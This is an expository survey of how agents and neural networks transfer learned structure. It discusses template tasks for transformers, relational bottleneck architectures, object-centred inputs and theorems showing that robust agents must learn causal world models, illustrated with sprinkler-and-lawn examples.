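What an agent shares between places can determine whether it transfers anything. Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated maze of concentric rings whose gates could open or close between visits. Each ring had one of two states, which affected the best route. Neighbouring rings had the same state in 90% of cases, so an agent that saw one ring's state could predict the next ring's.

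Sun left one pair of neighbouring rings out of training and compared how well four agents predicted its behaviour. The first used no past experience, the second had an episodic memory that could reuse only an exact stored transition, and the third kept separate statistics for each pair of rings. All three predicted the state correctly in about 56.6% of cases. The fourth pooled its experience from all the other pairs and was correct in 89.8% of cases, close to the 90% maximum that the random changes allowed.

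The successful agent kept a single shared estimate of how often neighbouring rings have the same state. It counted matches and mismatches, starting from a prior that favoured neither. If the prior is equivalent to one imagined case of each kind, nine matches and one mismatch give an estimate of (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.83. With more experience the estimate approaches 0.90. The agent can apply it immediately to a pair it has never seen.

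Sun designed both the maze, in which every pair follows the same rule, and the memory, which treats all pairs as equivalent. The agent learned how strong the relation was, but it didn't have to discover that different places shared it. As a check, Sun ran a version in which neighbouring rings matched only half the time. After 64 episodes in that version, the pooled memory's accuracy was still about 50%.

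The episodic memory failed because it required the location to match. If it had stored only whether the two rings matched, not which rings they were, copying one randomly chosen episode would have given the right answer in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Taking the majority of many episodes would have brought this close to 90%. So recall from episodes could also have solved this task if someone had removed the right surface feature from the keys.

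### Recognising which structure applies

Sun's agent had only one relation to apply, and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learned one kind of structure at a time. An agent that knows several structures must also work out which one it is in. In their 2020 paper, Mark and colleagues built a model that does this with Bayes' rule:

P(form, size | observations) ∝ P(observations | form, size) × P(size | form) × P(form)

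The form is a kind of structure, such as a hexagonal grid or a set of linked groups. The model calculates how well each known form explains the observed links at different sizes, and combines this with the form's prior probability. In the simulations, it identified the right form and size and could then infer missing links. When the researchers forced it to treat a hexagonal grid as a set of linked groups, its inferences about missing links were less accurate than chance.

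People also transfer habits that suit a structure. In a second experiment, participants who had already learned networks of linked groups were more likely to choose pictures that connected one group to another, even when this took them further from their target. This habit would have had no purpose in a hexagonal grid, but the new network also consisted of groups, and overall these participants reached their targets in fewer steps.

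Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, address another part of the recognition problem. Their simulated agent has to visit four rewarded locations in a repeating order, and the locations change from one block of trials to the next. The agent keeps the order as a schema and learns only which location fills each position. It can also store several assignments of locations to positions, infer which one fits the current maze, or create a new one. It did better than agents without a schema, including some trained on more data. But Van de Maele and colleagues mostly gave it one schema, so it chose between sets of locations, not between structures.

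None of these methods helps much with a structure the agent has never encountered. If the model of Mark and colleagues includes only two forms, their probabilities add up to 1 even when neither fits. Suppose both forms are equally likely beforehand and the observations have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the first and 10⁻⁴⁵ under the second. The model will assign the first form a probability of 0.99999, although that form explains the observations very badly. Softmax recall has the same flaw, because its weights add up to 1 even when nothing relevant is in memory.

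An agent could avoid using the wrong map by allowing for the possibility that no known form applies. If none did, it would have no map to reuse and would need to learn the new relations from experience. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine took hundreds of environments to learn how a grid works.

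## Neural networks that generalise to symbols they have never seen

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine handled new arrangements of objects, but it drew every object from the same set of 45. A stricter test uses items that never appeared in training. In the smallest version, a network learns that AA and BB are "same" and that AB and BA are "different", then has to classify CC and CD. It has learned nothing about C or D, so it can succeed only by using the relation between the two symbols in each string.

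### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) generalises this test to "template tasks". A template is a string of wildcards, written as Greek letters, and sometimes ordinary symbols. To make an example, a program replaces every occurrence of a wildcard with the same symbol. Different wildcards must get different symbols, and none may get a symbol already in the template. The template ααβST can therefore produce QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

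Every template has a label. In the smallest task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A network generalises to unseen symbols if it gives the right label to any string that matches a template, whatever symbols the string contains.

Many familiar problems are template tasks. The program "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" prints 1 whatever the variables are called. The answer to "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?" is 5 whether Alice gives Bob oranges or Rob gives Ada apples. Template tasks test far transfer and, unlike the disguised mazes of Zheng and colleagues, are also out-of-distribution.

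### Why fully connected networks fail

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such a network does not learn to generalise to unseen symbols, however much training data it gets. Their proof assumes the network has a separate input for each symbol in each position. With four symbols and two positions, there are eight inputs, and the string CD switches on two of them, "C first" and "D second".

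If only A and B appear in training, the inputs for C and D are always zero. The weights on those inputs don't affect the network's answers during training, so they stay essentially random. The strings CC and CD both switch on the "C first" input. They differ only in whether they switch on "C second" or "D second", and the weights on those two inputs come from the same random distribution. Averaged over many random starts, the network therefore gives CC and CD the same output.

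But the correct outputs are +1 and −1. The best shared output is 0, which has a squared error of 1 on each string, no better than a network that ignores its input. Training on more symbols doesn't help, because the inputs for the test symbols remain unused during training. Some weights solve the task, but the usual training methods don't find them.

The result depends on how the network receives its symbols. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represented each symbol by a fixed list of d random numbers. A new symbol then uses the same d inputs as the old ones, so none of the weights it needs are untrained. They show that four hidden units are enough to compute

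score = |S(z₁) + S(z₂)| − k × |S(z₁) − S(z₂)|

where z₁ and z₂ are the two lists, S adds up the numbers in a list, and k is a positive weight. If the symbols are the same, the second term is zero and the score is positive. If they differ, the score is negative with probability (2/π) × arctan(k), which is 0.94 when k is 10 and 0.99 when k is 100. The remaining errors come from different symbols whose numbers happen to have nearly the same sum.

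Tong and Pehlevan found that networks whose internal features changed a lot during training learned the task from few symbols, while those whose features barely changed could need a number of symbols that grows with the square of d. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes similar success on the harder task of judging whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation, again provided that each symbol is spread over many inputs.

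### When transformers succeed

Transformers can learn any template task whose templates never produce the same string, according to the main theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues. For a string x with the correct label y, the network's output f(x) satisfies

|f(x) − y| ≤ C√(log(1/δ) / n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples and δ is a probability of failure that the reader can choose. The constants C and c depend on the templates, their labels, the noise in the labels and the design of the network.

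The remaining quantity, ρ, measures how diverse the data is. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a wildcard in an example of a given template. If a program picks symbols at random from a set of 100, a given symbol appears in an example of αβ with probability 2/100, so ρ is 50. With 10,000 symbols, ρ is 5,000 and the second term of the bound is a tenth as large. Adding examples made from the same 100 symbols reduces only the first term.

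The theorem applies to a very wide transformer with one layer, in which only the final weights change during training. It gives no value for C, so it guarantees that the network will eventually succeed but not how much data it will need. In experiments with ordinary small transformers, performance on unseen variable names improved with more data, but even the task with two short programs required a great many examples. Training all the weights took fewer examples than training only the last layer.

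Diversity as measured by ρ is also a rough guide to generalisation. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the theorem to networks that choose between categories, and show that it also matters which training examples share symbols. With 100 symbols, two examples of αα share a symbol 1% of the time, an example of αα and one of αβ 2% of the time, and two examples of αβ about 4% of the time. A single number can't capture these differences. Networks trained on two sets with the same ρ and the same amount of overlap can generalise differently if the overlap is spread evenly in one set, while in the other a few examples overlap with many.

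### Alike because of how they relate to the rest

The proof is also relevant to whether far transfer is only similarity in a better representation. The transformer in the theorem bases its prediction on the new string's similarity to every training string, using a measure that comes from the network's structure. AA and BB can be far apart by that measure but equally similar to CC, DE and almost every other string, because most strings share no symbols with either. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call a string's set of similarities to other strings its "similarity profile", and the network treats strings with the same profile alike.

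An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that strings without symbols in common have these similarities:

| New string | Similarity to "same" training strings | Similarity to "different" training strings |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CD | 0.5 | 1.0 |

CC is closer to the "different" strings than to the "same" ones, so an agent that recalled the most similar examples would give it the wrong label. A network that can weight similarities freely could instead compute

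output = 30 × (similarity to "same" strings) − 16 × (similarity to "different" strings)

For CC this is 9 − 8 = 1, and for CD it is 15 − 16 = −1, so both labels are correct. The prediction still depends entirely on similarities, but the nearest examples don't decide it. Softmax recall couldn't produce this result because its weights are never negative.

The similarity measure still has to depend on the relation. In a fully connected network with one input per symbol and position, the similarity of two strings depends only on how many positions contain the same symbol in both. For strings made of new symbols, that number is always zero, so all four entries in the table would be equal and no choice of weights could separate CC from CD. A transformer's attention layers compare the symbols within a string, so a string with a repeated symbol has a different profile from one without.

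The example also suggests why transformers need diverse data. The two rows of the table are nearly proportional, so the network needs large weights of opposite sign, which magnify small errors. If a few shared symbols raised the average similarity of CC to the "different" strings from 0.50 to 0.55, the output would fall from 1 to 0.2.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues changed the transformer to make repetition easier to detect. An attention layer normally compares symbols through learned matrices. They added a direct comparison of the symbols' embeddings, which gives a large value when two positions contain the same symbol, and scaled it by a trainable number. Adding this one number to each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) reduced the data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

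### Copying a symbol the network has never produced

In the tasks so far, the answer is a familiar label even when the symbols are new. But when a program prints a variable's value, the network may have to output a new symbol. In the simplest case, the template and its label are both α. The network trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, then has to answer D when it sees D.

Transformers fail to copy symbols they have never seen as their embeddings gain dimensions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that at the start of training, a very wide network gets better at copying the training symbols without getting better at copying a new one. Each training step strengthens the path from one symbol's embedding to the same symbol in the output. Random embeddings with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so strengthening the path for a training symbol has almost no effect on the path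 for a new one.

The repair again adds one trainable number, b, to each attention head, which now also passes along b times the original embedding. Training on A raises b, and a higher b helps the network copy every symbol, including D. The proof covers only the start of training, but in experiments the network failed in the same way and the same repair worked. Adding both extra numbers to each head of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, also slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text. This added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million.

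In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The networks had to write out each step of the reasoning, which required copying the symbols. Standard networks failed when even one symbol was new. With a copying mechanism and diverse training data, they could handle one new symbol, but they failed when all the symbols were new, however diverse the data.

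Networks can fail on problems made entirely of new symbols because the embeddings of unused symbols become nearly identical during training. An unused symbol is never the right answer, so each training step pushes all such symbols away from the right answers in much the same direction. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights towards zero, also shrinks the differences between these embeddings. A network that can copy a new symbol may then be unable to tell two new symbols apart. When Lazić and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values or reset them every 100 steps, networks with the copying mechanism and enough diversity could solve problems made entirely of new symbols.

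They found traces of the same collapse in Google's Gemma 3 language models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the unused tokens' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the largest model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. When the researchers trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. The collapse slowed learning but did not prevent it. Most of the other experiments used small networks on one kind of problem.

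### Passing on only the comparisons

A designer can also force a network to use relations by restricting the information it passes on. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, describe networks that compare items with one another and pass on only the results of the comparisons. They call any such restriction a relational bottleneck.

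Consider the sequence dog, cat, dog, which has the pattern ABA. Suppose the embedding of the dog is (1, 0) and that of the cat is (0, 1). The dot products between the three items are:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second item | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third item | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence plane, car, plane, with the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) for the plane and (−0.8, 0.6) for the car, gives the same table of dot products. If the rest of the network receives only this table, it can't distinguish the two sequences, and whatever it learned about dogs and cats applies immediately to planes and cars.

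The Compositional Relation Network, or CoRelNet, turns each item into an embedding, computes the table and passes it to an ordinary network that produces the answer.

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) reaches a similar result with an episodic memory. It takes the items one at a time and stores each item's embedding as a key. The value stored with each key comes from the controller, a separate part of the network that never receives the embeddings. When the next item arrives, the network uses that item's embedding as the query in the recall formula. If the first and third pictures both show a dog, the third picture gives the controller back the value it stored with the first, but no information that the picture shows a dog.

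Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN on rules such as ABA, with 100 possible objects. When all the objects appeared in training, most of the networks they compared did well. When they trained the networks on only five objects and tested them on the other 95, only the ESBN did well. Networks with a similar memory but no separation between items and values needed about ten times as much training on relational tasks and generalised less well, so memory alone doesn't explain the result.

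Comparing items in pairs is not enough either. An earlier architecture, the Relation Network, compares every pair of items with a general-purpose network, which can pass on details of the items, such as the fact that one is a dog. Later layers can then learn shortcuts that work only for the training objects. A dot product reduces each pair to a single number, which leaves little room for such details.

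A single similarity score can't express that a red circle and a red square have the same colour but different shapes. The dot product of two embeddings is also the same in either order, so it can't represent "larger than". The Abstractor, a version of the transformer with a relational bottleneck, solves the first problem by making several sets of comparisons in parallel. It solves the second by computing queries and keys with different matrices, so comparing A with B can give a different result from comparing B with A. When trained to sort objects, it learned faster than a standard transformer.

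The difficulty of combining several relations also appears in a more recent design. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network that represents each object as a string of bits and compares corresponding bits. The pattern of matches and mismatches is familiar even when the objects, and therefore their strings, are new. The network held up well when training included very few objects. On unseen shapes, however, its accuracy started lower than that of transformer-based networks and fell as much, and the gap grew with the number of relations in the task.

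### What the bottleneck discards

Webb and colleagues define a relational task as one in which the relations between the items contain all the information the items carry about the answer. An agent that keeps only the relations loses nothing it needs for such a task, but on any other task its accuracy is limited however long it trains. For example, it cannot learn to press the left button after dog, cat, dog and the right button after plane, car, plane. Both sequences produce the same table of relations, so the agent must respond to both in the same way, and it will be wrong half the time if they are equally common.

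The same problem arises when the answer is one of the items. From the table, a network can work out that the missing picture matches the first one, but it can't produce the picture. If the task offers a choice of pictures, the network can include each option in the comparisons and pick the one that matches. Otherwise, the network needs a separate path from the original item to the output, similar to the copying mechanism for transformers.

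The bottleneck also depends on its input embeddings. If the embeddings of a dog and a wolf have a dot product of 0.9, the sequence dog, wolf, dog produces nearly the same table as three identical pictures. The encoder has to learn which differences matter, and what it learns may not carry over to objects very different from those in its training.

However, training with a bottleneck can improve the embeddings. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained a network to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness, using only the distance between their embeddings. The network learned faster than an ordinary one and generalised sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Its embeddings also represented size and brightness along separate directions, though the training did not identify these as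 the two relevant properties.

A second experiment, with four-sided figures, compared the relational network with one trained by a standard method for learning image similarity. The regularity of a figure (for example, whether it had parallel sides) was easier to read from the relational network's embeddings. But a simple classifier could identify the category of figure from those embeddings only 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the standard network. This is a small sign of the trade-off, and it appeared in the embeddings, before the comparison discarded anything.

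People's recall of the Karla the hawk stories showed that they don't discard the items either. Webb and colleagues suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some information about the items through. A designer would then have to decide how much, because every detail can help when an item's identity matters but can also let the network learn a shortcut that fails on new objects.

### Objects and hidden rules

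A milder way to encourage relational learning is to organise the input around objects without discarding their features. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* tested this in a puzzle with nine coloured shapes on a six-by-six board. The agent must move each piece into one of four buckets and learns only whether each move is allowed. A hidden rule might assign each colour to a bucket or require the agent to use the buckets in a fixed order.

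The researchers trained transformers on two versions of the input. The feature-centred version had a separate map of the board for each colour and each shape, so the agent had to work out that a mark on the map for red and a mark in the same place on the map for squares belonged to one piece. The object-centred version listed each piece with its colour, shape and position together.

Transfer was measured as the number of moves an agent needed to learn a rule after earlier training, divided by the number it needed from scratch, so a ratio below 1 means that the earlier training helped. With object-centred input, learning one rule about the order of buckets helped agents learn others of the same kind, but often interfered with learning rules about colours and shapes, which formed a separate group. With feature-centred input, transfer was so erratic that agents sometimes took longer to relearn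 a rule than agents starting from scratch took to learn it.

The researchers also combined rules, in one case requiring the agent to take pieces in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. After learning the two parts separately, agents with object-centred input learned this combination in about a fifth of the usual number of moves. Agents with feature-centred input still needed close to the usual number in most cases.

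A second combination joined a rule that assigned colours to buckets with one that fixed the order of the buckets:

| Earlier training | Feature-centred input | Object-centred input |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Large benefit | About 0.5 |
| Colour rule only | About 0.13 | Clear benefit |
| Bucket-order rule only | Small benefit | Above 1.7 |
| Two unrelated rules | Mostly 1.2 to 1.8 | Above 3 in several cases |

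Unrelated rules did much more harm with object-centred input, which the researchers attribute to the stronger abstractions these agents had learned. That explanation fits the pattern within and between families, but it doesn't explain every result in the table well. Learning the bucket-order rule first did harm with object-centred input, even though it was part of the new rule. The lowest ratio in the table came from feature-centred input, so agents given that input could also transfer a great deal when the rules suited it.

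The two versions differ in the actions available to the agent as well as in how they represent pieces. The agent chooses among 144 combinations of square and bucket with feature-centred input, and among 36 combinations of piece and bucket with object-centred input. Some of the difference in transfer could come from these different sets of actions.

The study also tested trained agents in unfamiliar conditions. When pieces appeared on squares that were empty throughout training, the error rate of agents with feature-centred input rose from 25–35% to 55–75% on most rules. When boards held 16 pieces instead of nine, the errors of agents with object-centred input increased only modestly on rules that matched colours or shapes to buckets, but often much more on rules about order. Because the two groups faced different changes, these results can't show which input generalises better.

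Neither test included a new colour or shape. Both versions have one input for each of the four colours, so the agents had no way to represent a fifth. The agents transferred between rules about familiar colours and shapes, whereas the template tasks keep the rule and replace the symbols.

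## What an agent must have learned if it adapts to many changes

The successes of matching programs, reusable maps and relational bottlenecks show that some access to relational structure can help an agent, but not that an agent needs it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned what causes what in its environment if it can adapt to every change in a broad class.

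### A sprinkler and a lawn

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Suppose a garden has a sprinkler that is on half the time. The lawn is wet with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.3 when it is off, since it sometimes rains. The model has two variables and one arrow, from the sprinkler to the lawn. The lawn's probabilities come from an abstract example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

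An intervention changes a variable from outside. If it fixes the variable at one value, it removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Switching the sprinkler on raises the probability of a wet lawn from 0.6 to 0.9. Soaking the lawn with a hose has no effect on the sprinkler, which is still on with probability 0.5. But someone who finds the lawn wet should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

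Observation alone isn't enough to determine the direction of causation. In a second garden, the lawn is wet 60% of the time, and a badly wired sensor turns the sprinkler on with probability 0.75 when the lawn is wet and 0.125 when it is dry. Every combination of wet or dry lawn and running or idle sprinkler is exactly as common as in the first garden. Soaking the lawn with a hose distinguishes the two gardens, because in the second it raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 0.75.

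### The theorem

In the theorem, an agent makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and on the environment. For example, it might predict whether the lawn is wet and earn one point if it is right. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide well without further training. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls below the best possible expected reward.

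The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with one that depends only on the old value. Examples are setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a constant, or swapping "on" and "off". The agent must also handle mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its decisions determine a causal model of all the variables that influence the reward. Each probability P′ in this model is close to the true probability P:

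|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent's decisions therefore determine the exact model, while an imperfect agent's decisions determine an approximation that may leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities, such as those that make a variable affect how much the reward varies but never its average.

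Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. An agent that had to discover the change would need at least as much knowledge, so the theorem applies to it too.

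### Recovering the model from switches

The proof involves finding the changes at which the agent's best decision switches. A researcher who knows how the agent earns points, but none of the garden's probabilities, can ask what the agent would predict under any change.

With the sprinkler off, the agent predicts a dry lawn. With the lawn soaked by a hose, it predicts a wet one. The researcher now mixes the two changes, turning the sprinkler off with probability q and soaking the lawn with probability 1 − q. The lawn is then dry with probability 0.7q, so the agent should predict "dry" only if 0.7q is above 0.5, which means q is above 5/7. The researcher observes the switch at 5/7 and calculates

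P(dry | sprinkler off) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7

To find the probability that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is on, the researcher mixes turning the sprinkler on with a change that dries the lawn. The agent switches at q = 5/9, so the probability is 0.5 / (5/9) = 0.9. The sprinkler therefore affects the lawn. Causal models of this kind contain no loops, so the lawn can't also affect the sprinkler.

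The proof then works backwards from the reward. If the researcher leaves the sprinkler alone and mixes the unchanged garden with a dried lawn, the agent switches at q = 5/6, so the lawn is normally wet with probability 0.6. The researcher already knows how the lawn responds to the sprinkler, so the only unknown is s, the probability that the sprinkler is on. Solving 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6 gives s = 0.5. In a longer chain of causes, the researcher uses each known link to help find the one before it.

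An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.1, the first switch may come anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the researcher's estimate of 0.7 could be from 0.64 to 0.78. If its regret is at most 0.02, the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it can recover causal models from decisions alone.

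They also prove the converse. Anyone with the causal model can calculate the best decision after any of these changes, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. The model also works for other rewards that depend on the same variables. For example, an agent that has learned to predict the state of the lawn under every change has also learned enough to decide when to bring in the washing.

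The theorem is about the information an agent's decisions contain, not how the agent stores it. An agent might use an embedding that places each change close to memories of the right response. If its decisions were good under every mixture, they would still switch in the right places, and a researcher could recover the model from them. Recall by similarity could therefore be how an agent stores causal knowledge, but the agent would still need that knowledge.

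### Why most far transfer falls outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. It therefore covers an agent that predicts whether the lawn is wet, but not one that controls the sprinkler. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version without this assumption, extending the result to robots and other agents that act on their surroundings.

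The theorem also assumes that no single decision is always best, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to learn anything. The agent must also adapt to a very large set of changes, including changes to variables it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to adapt to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but less of it.

The most important assumption for far transfer is that the variables stay the same. Richens and Everitt state that changing the set of variables is not an intervention. The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier paper also starts from a complete list of variables.

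Suppose an agent that has mastered the garden moves to a house with a heater and a room that may be warm or cold. The probabilities relating the heater to the room might be the same as those relating the sprinkler to the lawn. But no intervention on the sprinkler or the lawn turns them into a heater and a room, so the agent could have zero regret after every change to the garden and still treat the house as completely new. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out that the agent will notice the analogy.

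The disguised mazes of Zheng and colleagues are a borderline case. The marker remains the same variable, and the disguise replaces each of its values according to a fixed rule, as a local intervention does. In the problem of the fortress and the tumour, however, rays and tissue replace soldiers and roads. Transfer between such different settings is what people most often mean by far transfer, and it requires a mapping between two sets of variables, which the theorem does not cover.

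### New goals in the same environment

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in an environment that never changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers environments with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. A goal may have several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

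Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of depth 51 reveal P to within 0.1, and goals of depth 5,001 reveal it to within 0.01. At depth 5,001, even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent reveals P to within about 0.014.

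This proof also uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. The door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more" up to r = 6 and on "at most" from r = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the button opens the door.

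Agents that plan only one step ahead are an exception, because they need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that these agents' choices can't be used to derive useful bounds on any of the probabilities.

They also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions, in an environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. But they performed well enough on average for the researchers to recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

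Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A transition model gives the probability of each combination of sprinkler and lawn at the next step. If each combination is as likely in the ordinary garden as in the one with the sensor, an agent can plan equally well in both without knowing which it is in. It would need to know which garden it is in only if someone else began using a hose.

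*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and perform well only on average. Their choices reveal the effects of actions but not, in general, counterfactuals, such as whether the door would have opened on a particular occasion if the agent had pressed a different button.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities when it can't observe the full state, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. After its initial bet, the agent can succeed by moving at random, and it may not know when it has reached the goal. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to observations, an agent that could observe nothing useful would not need to know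 the environment.

Nayebi uses tests of what an agent will observe to prove that its memory must distinguish between pasts that lead to clearly different predictions. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction that its tasks never test. An agent that has only worked in one warehouse therefore need not represent the layout separately from that warehouse.

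### Why one environment is not enough

An agent that only watches the garden can't tell whether the sprinkler wets the lawn or the lawn controls the sprinkler, however long it watches. It could do so by comparing the garden in spring with the same garden in autumn, when the owner uses the sprinkler less:

| Season | Sprinkler on | Lawn wet when sprinkler is on | Lawn wet when sprinkler is off | Sprinkler on when lawn is wet |
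|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Autumn | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |

The lawn responds to the sprinkler in the same way in both seasons, but the probability that the sprinkler is on, given a wet lawn, changes. If the sprinkler affects the lawn, one change explains both rows. If the lawn controlled the sprinkler, both the lawn and the sensor would have had to change, in just the right way to keep the middle columns constant. The comparison favours the first explanation, provided the agent can assume such coincidences are rare.

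Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion about learning to predict. To keep predicting well after its environment changes, a system must solve a hidden causal discovery problem. It can't solve that problem with data from a single environment unless it makes extra assumptions.

An agent trained in only one set of environments may also come to rely on surface features. Suppose an agent can predict where a reward is from floor colour or from the reward's usual relation to the entrance. In one set of mazes, colour is right 95% of the time and the relation 90%, so an agent trained only there should prefer colour. If colour is right only 50% of the time in a second set and the relation is still right 90% of the time, colour averages 72.5% across equal numbers of each, and the relation becomes the better guide. Invariance methods build on this by looking for predictors that work equally well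 in every training environment.

More data helps only if it includes cases where the coincidence doesn't hold. A million more mazes from the first set would only strengthen the agent's reliance on colour. This may partly explain why people form better schemas from two stories than from one, and why transformers need many different symbols to learn a template.

In *The Coordinate System Problem in Persistent Structural Memory for Neural Architectures*, Basu (2026) tried to separate structure from surface. A network classified sequences of 128 symbols according to hidden patterns and kept a table of which internal routes had led to correct answers. Basu then erased everything the network had learned except this table and trained it on new tasks. Some of these tasks used the same patterns with different symbols, and others used different patterns.

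The table made almost no difference. On the two tasks with the same patterns, average accuracy during training was 0.700 and 0.701 with the old table, and 0.699 and 0.702 without it. On the other two, the table lowered accuracy by 0.004. Basu attributes this to the table having recorded routes specific to the old symbols, because a single source task offers no contrast between structure and surface.

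The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The differences are tiny, and each average comes from only three runs. Basu says the results come from one source task, but the table labels them as coming from a memory that combined two. Adding a second source with different symbols did not produce significant transfer either.

Basu attributes this second failure to how the network organised its routes. Two separately trained networks gave their internal slots different roles, so an entry in one table had no clear counterpart in the other. Fixing the slots in advance seemed to help in three runs, but the benefit disappeared in ten. Varied environments may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent must also represent what it learns in a form it can compare across environments.

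### What modelling structure demands of an agent

An agent needs suitable variables before it can apply what it knows about the garden to the house. It has to represent the heater as on or off and the room as warm or cold. A camera image contains neither variable explicitly, and both theorems take the variables or states as given.

The agent must also represent relations separately from the garden. "The sprinkler wets the lawn" is too specific to apply to a heater, so the agent needs a more general relation, such as "a device changes the state of its surroundings". It then has to bind the parts of this relation to new things, with the heater in the role of the sprinkler and the room in the role of the lawn. If it reverses these roles, it may try to turn on the heater by warming the room.

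Next, the agent must choose which structure applies. If the heater has a thermostat, the room's temperature also affects the heater, and the house partly resembles the garden with the sensor. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that keeps probabilities for the current state and the change that may have occurred, so it can plan before it is sure of either. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people also build new causal models as they need them, and these models can be useful even when incomplete.

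Finally, the agent has to test what its chosen structure predicts. It could warm the room with a fire and check whether the heater turns off. If it does, the simple sprinkler model is wrong, and the agent should revise it before relying on it for a longer plan.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that learns a separate causal graph for each condition that changes what causes what. For example, pushing a door opens it unless it is locked. The same agent infers from its observations which graph applies and tests causal links by changing one variable and seeing whether another responds. It earns extra reward for exploring where it is unsure of those links.

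Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on out-of-distribution states in a simulated environment. When the links between variables formed a fork and two variables were noisy, it predicted what would happen next with 63% accuracy, compared with 48% for an agent that did not check links by intervening. When the links formed a chain, the figures were 52% and 50%, a difference well within the variation between runs. All the graphs used the same variables, so the agent never had to apply a familiar structure to new ones.

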